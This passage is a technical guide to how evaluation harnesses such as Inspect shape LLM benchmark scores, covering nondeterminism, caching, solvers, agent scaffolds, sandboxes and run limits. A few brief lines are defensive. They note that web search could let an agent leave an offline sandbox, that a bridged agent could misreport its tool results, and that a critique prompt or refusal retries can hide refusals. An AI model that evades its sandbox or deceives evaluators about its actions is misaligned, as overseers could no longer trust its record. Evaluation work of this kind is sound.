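Identical requests often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the replies should therefore match. This happens even with requests to the same server on the same day.

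The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of values for every token. If its two most probable tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

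Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the many parallel threads on a GPU, whose order of execution can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same GPU 1,000 times gave identical results. The lab points instead to changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The GPU divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the reply to one user can depend on how many other people are using the server.

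To test this, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on that system. In a speed test with a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds and the improved deterministic version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into the SGLang engine.

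Different machines can still produce different outputs after the batch problem is fixed. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this with numbers stored in BF16, FP16 and FP32. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 and FP16 both use 16, but FP16 uses more of them for precision.

For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the BF16 figure amounts to fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the BF16 standard deviation was 1.0 point. The text of the replies was much less stable than the scores. In BF16, more than 90% of the MATH500 problems got different replies in different set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The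 two reasoning models varied most, probably because a long chain of reasoning gives a near-tie more chances to occur.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied these near-ties directly in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They ran models of up to 7 billion parameters in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts got different replies. With one small model, 59 of 100 GSM8K prompts diverged. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point the researchers measured.

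Different text can still get the same score. On the programming problems in HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same tokens in both formats for only 26% of prompts, but running its code gave the same outcome for 98%. On GSM8K, the same model's answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the total score almost the same, which is a reason to compare runs question by question.

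FP32 is the obvious remedy for people who run their own models, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was nearly as stable. Evaluators who test a model through an API usually have neither option. They can instead run each question several times at a temperature above zero and report the average with error bars, as Yuan and colleagues also recommend.

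### Saving and reusing replies

Model calls cost money, so many adapters can keep a response cache, a store of earlier requests and their replies. When the harness repeats a request, the cache returns the saved reply without calling the model. Prefix caching, by contrast, avoids only part of the computation, and the model still generates a new reply.

A cache looks up each reply by a key, usually a short code calculated from the request. The key has to cover everything that could change the reply, including the exact model version, the full prompt, any tools and the generation settings. If it omits one of these, two different requests can share a key, and the second gets the reply stored for the first.

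In the lm-evaluation-harness, the cache key covers the type of request and its arguments but not the model, so users need a separate cache file for each model. If two models share a file and get the same prompts, the harness reuses the first model's saved replies for the second, and both end up with the same score. Two copies of one model in different number formats would likewise appear to give identical replies.

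Repeats of the same question need different treatment. The lm-evaluation-harness skips the cache lookup when a generation request has random sampling turned on because, according to a comment in the code, all repeats of a sample would otherwise be identical. If an evaluator asked a model the same question five times to estimate how often it answers correctly, reusing the first reply would give either five correct answers or five wrong ones, even if the true rate were 60%. The code checks only the "do_sample" setting, so a task author who raises the temperature also needs to turn on "do_sample" to skip the lookup. Another solution is to include the repeat number in the cache key, which keeps the five replies separate and lets a later rerun reuse all of them.

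A cache can also hide the instability described above. If an evaluator repeats a temperature-zero run and every reply comes from the cache, the replies will match even if the model or its host is unstable. The cache will also keep returning an old model's replies after the provider has replaced it. Inspect's caches can expire after a set time, which limits this problem, but checking whether a hosted model has changed requires turning the cache off.

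## The solver: from a single prompt to an agent

The solver controls what the model reads for each sample and how many times the harness calls the model. It can be one line of code or a complete coding agent built by another company, so a score means little without a description of the solver that produced it.

### A single call

The factual quiz in the UK AI Security Institute's introductory guide to Inspect uses only generate() as its solver, which sends the sample's input to the model and keeps the reply. According to the institute's *inspect_ai.solver*, Inspect also uses generate() when a task doesn't specify a solver.

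The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* explains that every Inspect solver is a function that receives an object called TaskState, usually changes it, and returns it. TaskState describes one sample while the harness is working on it. Its "messages" field holds the conversation, which starts with the sample's input, and its "output" field holds the model's latest reply. Other fields hold the original input, the answer choices, the metadata, any tools and the repeat number. The solver also receives a function that calls the model, and the solver generate() consists of one line that runs this function.

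Because every solver takes and returns the same object, evaluators can chain them. This is what a chain of four does to Janet's question about the duck eggs:

| Solver | Change to the messages | Change to the output |
|---|---|---|
| system_message() | Adds general instructions before the question | None |
| prompt_template() | Rewrites the question to include instructions, such as ending with an "ANSWER:" line | None |
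| generate() | Adds the model's reply | Stores the reply |
| self_critique() | Adds a critique of the reply, then a second reply | Replaces the first reply with the second |

The order of the solver's steps matters. If a programmer puts generate() before prompt_template() and calls the model only once, the model answers the bare question, and the template is applied too late to affect the answer. The run finishes normally, but the scorer may look for an "ANSWER:" line that the model was not told to write.

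The `self_critique()` step makes two extra model calls, one for the critique and one for the revised answer. By default, the model under test criticises its own work. The built-in critique instructions include the claim that a good answer "NEVER refuses to answer". This is harmless in arithmetic, but in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it would push the model towards complying, which is the behaviour the test is supposed to detect.

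Templates can also leak answers. Inspect's prompt_template() fills its placeholders from the sample's metadata, which is useful for details such as a subject name. But if the metadata includes the worked solution to Janet's question, a template with a matching placeholder will put that solution in the prompt. TaskState also includes the target, so that a solver can score its own work when a task needs it. Keeping these fields from the model depends on writing the template and solver carefully.

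### Worked examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the real question, which show the model what kind of problem to expect and how to write the answer. A "25-shot" score comes from a prompt with 25 examples, and a "0-shot" score from a prompt with none.

Much of the benefit of including examples in a prompt seems to come from showing the model the format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which examples helped models even when the examples were irrelevant to the question. In other experiments, reordering the same examples changed accuracy greatly, and the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another. Models that can read long prompts became much less sensitive to order when researchers gave them hundreds of examples.

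An evaluator therefore has to fix which examples appear and in what order, or record the random seed used to select them. The examples must also come from outside the test questions, because otherwise the model may find the answer to one question in the prompt for another.

### Letters or full answers

For multiple-choice questions, Inspect's multiple_choice() solver adds a letter to each option. Its "cot" (chain of thought) setting prompts the model to reason before choosing. This setting is off by default and has no effect if the evaluator supplies a custom template. An evaluator who writes a template and turns the setting on could easily make the mistake of believing that the prompt includes an instruction to reason.

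Libraries word these prompts differently even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI compared four templates for the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The templates in the lm-evaluation-harness and OpenAI's simple-evals ask the model to think step by step, while those in OpenAI's script for gpt-oss and Groq's openbench don't. This difference probably matters less for models that reason without being asked. Consistent with this, Epoch AI did not find a significant effect of prompt and temperature on gpt-oss.

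The prompt mattered a lot for older models. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on ARC Challenge without worked examples, comparing cloze prompts, which hide the answer options from the model, with prompts that list the options by letter.

| Model | Cloze | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% ± 2.8 | 26.6% ± 2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% ± 2.8 | 42.8% ± 2.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% ± 2.8 | 25.9% ± 2.5 |
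| Mistral-7B | 50.1% ± 2.9 | 72.4% ± 2.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% ± 2.8 | 81.3% ± 2.2 |

When answering by letter, GPT-NeoX and Falcon scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, although their cloze scores show some knowledge of the answers. They apparently couldn't match an answer to its letter, which is a separate skill from scientific knowledge. Mistral and Mixtral could, and listing the options side by side presumably raised their scores.

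The models rank in almost the same order in both columns. Only the bottom two swap places, and their lettered scores are too close to separate. But comparing scores across columns is misleading. If one company reported Mixtral's cloze score and another reported Mistral's lettered score, the smaller Mistral model would appear to lead by 15.7 points.

Biderman and colleagues found that the lettered style gave results consistent with the published 25-shot ARC scores for Mixtral and Llama 2 70B, while the other prompts they tried did not. As far as they could tell, none of the technical reports documented which prompt style was used.

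### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

The largest figures for prompt sensitivity also come from older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by up to 56 points on one task, but its median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. The median better reflects what an evaluator would normally have seen.

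Recent models are less erratic, but the problem remains. *Brittlebench* (2026) added typing errors to the text of MMLU, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2%. That is small compared with Falcon's 14-point loss on ARC, but leading models often score so closely on MMLU that the variation can change their order. Adding typing errors is also a slightly different test from changing the template, since a harness always has to choose a template but rarely adds typing errors.

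*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tests that choice more directly. It compares four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, using five "wrappers" that ask for the same answer in different output formats. The 140,000 replies average 1,000 for each combination of model, task and wrapper. The researchers padded the prompts to similar lengths so that length would not explain the differences. They then calculated the range across wrappers for both accuracy and the share of replies that software could parse. Sensitivity to the wrapper differed sharply between models.

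The second range helps explain the first. Suppose a model's score falls when the prompt asks for JSON, a structured data format. If its replies are still valid JSON, the format has probably made the problem harder to solve. If they are invalid, the model may have found the right answer but lost the mark because of a formatting error, such as a missing bracket.

Sensitivity also depends on the task. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, used five wordings for each of two prompt styles, cloze and multiple choice. Scores were often similar across the five wordings but varied widely on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. The models, all instruction-tuned, tended to do slightly better with multiple choice, but there were exceptions. In one comparison, all four models scored above 0.60 in the cloze style but close to chance when the prompt listed the choices.

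A single fixed prompt makes a run repeatable, but it can't show whether another reasonable prompt would give a different result. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the number of variants and the method for combining their scores. Running three or four variants on part of the dataset would often be enough to reveal a serious problem.

### A follow-up that depends on the reply

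So far, each solver has run a fixed sequence of steps, but a solver's next step can also depend on the model's reply. UK AISI's tutorial has a small example that asks the model for the capital of Australia and lets it reply NEED_HINT to request a hint. If the reply is exactly NEED_HINT, the solver takes a hint from the sample's metadata ("It is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C."), adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. Otherwise, it returns the first reply.

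Even this short program contains choices that affect the score. A model that replies "NEED_HINT, please" gets no hint, because the text doesn't match exactly, and the scorer then marks the request as a wrong answer. A model that answers correctly after a hint gets the same mark as one that answers correctly without it. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check the log or write a scorer that gives less credit for answers after a hint.

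### How an agent solver works

An agent's solver lets the model decide how many steps to take. Inspect's standard agent is react(), named after a paper that combined reasoning with acting. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the loop that UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* describes runs like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context. It combines the evaluator's instructions with Inspect's default advice about using tools, and adds the sample's input and descriptions of the tools, such as a command line and a text editor.
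2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning and a tool call. It might ask to list the files in a directory.
3. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the result, often called an observation, to the conversation.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer conversation, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model has an answer, it calls a special tool named submit().

UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Agents* shows the core of this loop in fewer than twenty lines. That version stops as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, which can end a run too early because models sometimes write that they are about to use a tool but don't call it. In that case, react() sends a message asking the model to continue, or to submit its answer if it has finished. Two scaffolds with identical tools could therefore give different scores if only one sends this message.

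Inspect passes its agents a smaller object than TaskState, with only the messages and the latest output. The same agent can therefore work as a solver, a tool or a member of a team of agents. The object also doesn't contain the target, so the agent's code is less likely to reveal the answer by accident.

#### Repeated attempts

By default, react() accepts one submission. If the evaluator allows more, the scaffold runs the task's own scorer on each answer and reports wrong answers to the model, which can then continue working. UK AISI compares this to an engineer who runs tests after each attempt to fix a bug. Allowing several scored attempts is a reasonable model of that job, but a less suitable model of jobs where nobody checks the work until it is too late to correct it.

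The number of attempts can change a score substantially. If a model has a 40% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6³). Real attempts aren't independent, since the model remembers what failed. On a four-option question, for example, an agent that knew nothing could try three different letters and be right 75% of the time. A three-attempt score therefore shouldn't appear beside a one-attempt score without a label.

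Another setting resends a request when the provider's content filter blocks the reply. This is useful in a cybersecurity test, where a filter may block a harmless step on one try and allow it on the next. But in a test that measures refusals, resending would make the model look more willing to help than it is on a first request.

#### Context compression

Each model call includes the conversation so far, so a long run can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. By default, react() stops when this happens. The evaluator can instead turn on compaction, which shortens the model's input while Inspect keeps the full history.

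The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes several methods of shortening a conversation, which by default start when the input reaches 90% of the context window. Trimming drops the oldest messages and keeps 80% of the conversation, along with the original instructions. Editing removes older reasoning and all but the last three tool results. Summarising replaces the conversation with a summary, which the model under test writes unless the evaluator names another model. In native compaction, the provider shortens the conversation, and only some OpenAI and Anthropic models support this.

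Suppose an agent finds a password in the output of its fifth command and needs it after its fiftieth. Editing would probably have removed the password by then, though the agent could still see which command produced it and rerun that command. A summary might leave the password out. To reduce such losses, Inspect offers a memory tool that saves notes to files, and it can warn the model to use the tool before compaction begins.

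Inspect's recommended automatic setting shortens an agent's history with native compaction where the provider supports it and with a summary everywhere else. This is sensible for getting the best work from one agent. In a comparison, however, the same setting could shorten two models' histories in different ways, so an evaluator may prefer to use one method for both.

The threshold can also be wrong. If Inspect doesn't know a model's context window, it prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. Compaction then starts at about 115,000 tokens, even if the model could read a million. The agent would lose information unnecessarily, and the resulting failures could be mistaken for poor memory in the model.

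### Connecting an outside agent

Many evaluators want to test agents people already use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. These programs have their own prompts, tools and loops, and they send requests directly to a model API. Inspect connects them through a bridge that intercepts those requests.

UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* describes how Inspect connects an outside agent, such as Claude Code, to the model under test. Inspect starts the agent in the sandbox and gives it a local address, port 13131, in place of the provider's usual one. A small program called a proxy listens there. When Claude Code requests a reply from its model, the proxy passes the request to Inspect, which sends it through the model adapter to the model under test. The reply returns by the same route, and Claude Code treats it as if it had come from Anthropic's API. Claude Code runs its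 own tools in the sandbox and includes their results in its next request.

This lets users combine an agent from one company with a model from another. UK AISI's tutorial runs Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the task looks almost the same as one that uses react(). The setup can still differ from the ordinary product in several ways.

By default, the bridge ignores the outside agent's settings for temperature, reply length and reasoning effort, because they were chosen for a different model. Inspect's settings and the provider's defaults apply instead. Claude Code also makes background calls to a smaller, cheaper model, and the bridge sends these to the model under test unless the evaluator assigns them to another model. These calls may then go to a stronger model than they would in ordinary use, which could raise the cost and perhaps the score.

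Web search runs on the provider's computers, so an agent could use it to reach the internet from a sandbox with no network connection. The bridge blocks this tool unless the evaluator allows it, but most of the ready-made agents in Inspect SWE, the package that includes Claude Code, allow it by default. An evaluator who relies on the sandbox to keep an agent offline needs to check both settings.

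The outside agent can change too. According to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*, the package uses the current stable version of the agent unless the evaluator specifies one. The same task could run with different prompts and tools a month later without any edits by the evaluator. Specifying a version number prevents this. By default, the package also retries refusals and unexpected Claude Code crashes up to three times each.

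A bridged run also leaves a less reliable record. Inspect records every model call, but its only information about what happened inside the agent's own tools is what the agent includes in later requests. A faulty agent could report that a command succeeded when it had failed. UK AISI recommends a native agent such as react() when the model might try to deceive the evaluator and a reliable record of tool calls is important.

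### How much the scaffold changes a score

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested how the scaffold affects results on tau-bench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They ran three models on the same 15 retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. The tool-calling scaffold uses the provider's standard format for tools, and the few-shot scaffold adds example conversations. In "act", the model writes each action as text, and in "react", it writes some reasoning first. They ran each combination once, at temperature zero, with Claude Haiku 4.5 simulating the customer.

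| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 (11 tasks) | 0.667 (10) | 0.667 (10) |
| Few-shot | 0.733 (11) | 0.533 (8) | 0.600 (9) |
| Act | 0.667 (10) | 0.600 (9) | 0.667 (10) |
| React | 0.533 (8) | 0.467 (7) | 0.400 (6) |

GPT-4o scores 0.267 lower under react than under its best scaffolds. It ties with Sonnet under act but comes last under react, so the choice of scaffold affects how models rank as well as their scores. Some of the differences come from how strictly a scaffold handles mistakes. The tool-calling scaffold ends the task if the model writes a malformed tool call, while react lets the model recover. React still scored lowest despite this leniency.

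These scores can change between identical runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet with tool-calling, changing nothing, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two of the fifteen tasks went from failure to success. That increase is half the size of the largest scaffold effect. The simulated customer is also a language model, so its replies may have varied along with the agent's.

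The comparison of GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds has the same weakness. Eight tasks had different results under the two scaffolds, six in favour of tool-calling and two in favour of react. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. For Sonnet and Haiku, the figures are 38% and 45%.

The strongest sign of a real effect is that react came last for all three models. Adding up the changed tasks across the models gives a split of 15 to 5, but this counts the same 15 tasks three times and compares scaffolds chosen because they were the best and worst. The matrix is good reason to suspect that react is worse on these tasks, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect reliably or to rank the models.

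A larger test could detect a difference more reliably. If the true pattern matched GPT-4o's results, with about half the tasks changing outcome and a net loss of 27 points, a standard calculation suggests that 56 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The benchmark's retail set has 115 tasks. Detecting smaller differences would take more tasks or several runs of each.

Other researchers also found that tau-bench's official few-shot agent used examples that overlapped with the test set. The file they identified covers airline tasks, so these retail results may be unaffected, but Zhang and colleagues advise caution with the few-shot column. The fall of 0.267 doesn't depend on that column.

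The same paper demonstrates this more clearly on the group's own benchmark, where an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models submitted the same data in all five runs of one task, because the scaffold's code determined every important step. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still scored 1.000 against the true records, while GPT-4o scored 0.400 and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. Some of those zeros reflect trouble with writing out and submitting the records, so they don't show that the models made bad decisions at every step.

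The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified provides a larger sample of 500 tasks. In each, an agent repairs a fault in a real software project, and the project's tests check the repair. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If these are percentage points, they represent about 55 and 75 tasks, compared with four for GPT-4o's drop on tau-bench. These are maximum differences, so a typical change of scaffold may matter less.

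Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to its setup that improved scores significantly. The upgrade changed the scaffold, environments and token limits, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed. Epoch AI gave the setup a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, or four tasks. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a scaffold that uses many tokens could fail tasks it would otherwise finish, and the gap in success rates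 would grow.

### Choosing a scaffold

To compare models, evaluators usually give them all the same scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model in Terminus-2, which provides a command line and no specialised tools. UK AISI likewise recommends react() as the baseline for judging more elaborate agents, and warns that it can be surprisingly difficult to beat across varied tasks. Inspect's react() is a different program from the ReAct scaffold that scored poorly in the tau-bench results. It uses tool calls, so it probably has more in common with the tool-calling scaffold in that table.

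Epoch AI also favours a standard scaffold for comparisons, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for testing what the best systems can do. A model trained to work with particular tools may score below its ability in a simple loop. Adjusting the scaffold separately for each model is also risky, because the evaluator can keep changing it until the benchmark score rises, without making the agent any better at other work.

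A shared scaffold can still suit one model more than another. On tau-bench, switching from tool-calling to few-shot left Sonnet's score unchanged, but Haiku solved two fewer tasks. Epoch AI's coding scaffold includes both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style tool for applying changes to files, presumably so that neither company's models have to rely on unfamiliar tools.

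## The runner: scheduling, environments, limits and errors

How the runner handles scheduling, environments, limits and errors can change the score on agent tasks by several points, even with the same model, scaffold and samples. It hardly affects the score on a quiz of factual questions.

### From a task to a queue

Suppose an evaluator runs a capture-the-flag task with 100 samples, three times each. The runner queues 300 entries, one for each repeat of each sample. When a slot becomes free, it creates a sandbox for the next entry, copies in the sample's files and runs its setup script. It then calls the solver and enforces the limits while the agent works. When the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, the runner calls the scorer and then deletes the sandbox.

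Scoring has to happen before the environment is deleted, because a scorer often needs to inspect the files that the agent left behind. But scoring can also change those files. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grading code changed the environment it was grading and didn't restore it. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, but replaying the agents' recorded actions showed that the correct rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered agents' scores by 24 to 34 points, so it could also have changed the ranking of agents with similar scores. An evaluator can catch this kind of fault by scoring a finished sample twice and checking that the environment stays the same.

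### How many samples run at once

If each sample takes 15 minutes, running 300 of them one after another would take 75 hours, so the runner works on many at once. The main obstacle to running more at once is usually the provider's rate limit, which caps how much a customer can send per minute.

Inspect's max_connections setting limits how many requests can be in progress with one model, and UK AISI's *Options* gives the default as 10. Few runs now use that default, because UK AISI turned on automatic adjustment for all users in May 2026. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect starts with 20 requests at a time and doubles the number until the provider first refuses one for exceeding the rate limit. Inspect then raises the number by 5% a round, up to a maximum of 100. If there are further refusals, it cuts the number by a fifth, at most once every 15 seconds. Server errors and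 timeouts only pause the growth, since sending fewer requests wouldn't fix an outage.

Another setting, max_samples, limits how many samples can be in progress at once. It defaults to the connection limit, which suits a quiz, where nearly every sample is waiting for the model. An agent spends part of its time running commands, which leaves its connection idle, so UK AISI's *Parallelism* recommends more samples than connections for agent tasks. But too many samples sharing too few connections can increase the cost. If an agent waits more than five minutes between calls, Anthropic's prompt cache may expire, and the evaluator must pay full price for the whole conversation again.

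Running more samples at once is faster, but a crash can then destroy more work. If 100 samples start together and the process crashes halfway through, few may have finished. With ten running at a time, about half would be complete and at most ten would be in progress. If the samples are agent runs that would cost $2 each, starting all 100 together could waste around $100.

Inspect writes finished samples to the log in batches, usually of ten. It now also keeps them in a separate database on disk, so they are less likely to be lost in a crash. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, an evaluator has three days after a crash to recover finished samples from this database. Samples that were still running usually have to start again.

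### A sandbox for each sample

Every sample gets its own sandbox, even if the task defines only one configuration, so an agent that deletes a file can't affect another agent's work. Inspect's usual sandbox is a Docker container, an isolated set of files and programs that shares the host machine's operating system kernel. Plugins can provide others, such as full virtual machines or containers spread across a Kubernetes cluster.

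Containers start from an image, a saved copy of their files. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that the default image's name, "python:3.12-bookworm", can refer to a different image after its publisher releases an update. To get the same environment later, an evaluator has to pin the image by its digest, much as a commit hash pins a dataset. The runner in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Orchestration* downloads all images before the evaluation begins, presumably so that a slow or failed download doesn't interrupt a sample.

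If a command in an Inspect sandbox times out or the agent lacks permission to read a file, the model normally gets an error message and can try something else. If the connection to the container fails, Inspect ends the sample with an error and sends the model no message.

Some faults don't produce an error. When a command prints more than 10 MB, the built-in sandboxes keep only the last part of the output and report success, so an agent could draw conclusions from only part of a file. A sandbox may also repeat a command that timed out, up to twice, so a command that adds a line to a file could add it more than once.

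After scoring, Inspect removes the sandbox's containers and networks. If someone interrupts this step, leftover containers can keep using memory that later samples need, and the evaluator has to remove them with a separate command. NVIDIA's runner tries to stop leftover containers automatically when the program exits.

### Memory and infrastructure noise

Most agent benchmarks don't specify how much memory a container should have or how strictly to enforce that amount. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much these choices affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark that does recommend memory and processor figures for each task.

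Anthropic began the study after noticing that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. A container system has two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so even a momentary spike killed the container. The leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed temporary overuse.

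The researchers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the results for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

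Between 1x and 3x, far fewer containers crashed but the score barely moved, because most of the agents that ran out of memory would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that rise. The extra memory also let agents use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running memory-hungry tests.

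One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, which exhausts a small container before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only the standard library, which works in a small or large container. Either limit is reasonable, but they test different things, because a tight limit favours models that use few resources and a generous one helps models that use heavy tools.

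The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with several of its own models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models.

Chance can produce gaps of a similar size. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Infrastructure differences add to this variation, and repeating a test on the same cluster won't remove them. Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed resources and the kill limit, set far enough apart to absorb spikes but not so far that scores rise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks until the configurations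 are known to match.

### Limits on an agent's work

An agent can get stuck and continue making calls for hours, so evaluators normally set limits. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six for a sample:

| Limit | What Inspect counts |
|---|---|
| Messages | Everything in the conversation, including tool results |
| Turns | Replies from the model |
| Tokens | All tokens read and written, or only those written |
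| Time | Clock time |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting |
| Cost | Dollars, calculated from a price list |

Under the same message limit, an agent that calls three tools at once gets half as many turns as one that calls a single tool, because it adds four messages per turn instead of two. Token limits can also be reached while the conversation is still short, because each call counts the whole conversation again as input. If a conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, it reaches a limit of 500,000 on the 22nd call, when it is only 44,000 tokens long. Counting only output tokens avoids this repeated counting.

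A cost limit lets cheaper models use more tokens. In UK AISI's example price list, a million output tokens cost $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Ignoring input, $2 would buy 4 million tokens from GPT-6 Luna and 200,000 from Claude Sonnet 5.5. That is fair for measuring what a given budget can achieve, but it doesn't show how the models compare when they use the same number of tokens.

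When an agent reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores the work done so far instead of recording an error. This unfinished work usually fails, but in an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs that were graded had passed. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they gave a wrong answer, so their scores partly reflect how fast they worked.

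#### Why waiting shouldn't count

An ordinary time limit includes time the agent spends waiting for a busy API. Inspect waits three seconds before retrying a failed call, and the wait roughly doubles each time. The first eight waits add up to nearly 13 minutes. A sample with a 15-minute limit could therefore run out of time after only two minutes of work, and the scorer would probably mark it wrong.

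The evaluator can even cause this by running enough samples at once to trigger the rate limit. In a comparison of two models, the one with the busier provider would get less time to work. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its API slows down at busy times, though it hasn't measured the effect.

Inspect's working limit solves most of the problem because it doesn't count time spent on failed requests, the pauses between them, or waiting for a free connection or sandbox. It can't fully replace a time limit, because Inspect can't always tell when an outside agent is running its own commands, so a sample may work for much longer than the working limit allows. UK AISI's example sets a 10-minute working limit, with a 30-minute limit on clock time as a backstop.

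### Retrying a call, a sample or a run

When a model call fails because of a rate limit or a brief outage, Inspect repeats the call and the agent continues from the same point. By default, Inspect doesn't limit the number of retries. Repeating a failed call is the safest kind of retry because the model hasn't replied yet, so no result can influence the decision to try again.

Retrying a whole sample is riskier. Inspect doesn't do it by default, and UK AISI warns that it can bias the score. Suppose an agent solves a problem 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and crashes the scaffold with malformed output the other 30%. If crashes count as failures, it scores 40%. With one retry after each crash, it scores 52% (40% plus 40% of the 30% that crashed), although the agent is no better. UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether the results of retried samples differ noticeably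 from the rest.

If a run stops, the evaluator can restart it from its log, and Inspect will reuse the completed samples and run only the rest. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* describes a command that does this automatically, retrying up to ten times by default. Inspect matches old results to samples by their identifiers. If the samples have only automatic numbers and Inspect detects a shuffle, it reruns everything. It can't detect a shuffle done by the user's own code, so in that case it could attach an old result to the wrong question.

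A resumed run can also combine replies from different days. If the provider replaced the model in between, one score would describe two models.

Some samples never finish. If a few agents hang and the evaluator kills the process, an automatic retry will restart the same samples, which may hang again. Inspect can instead record the unfinished samples as errors and close the run. The evaluator can limit how many samples are handled this way, so that a run in which a provider outage affected most of the samples doesn't look like a completed evaluation.

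### What to do with crashed samples

Suppose a run has 500 samples, of which the model gets 300 right and 180 wrong, and 20 crash. The score depends on what happens to those 20:

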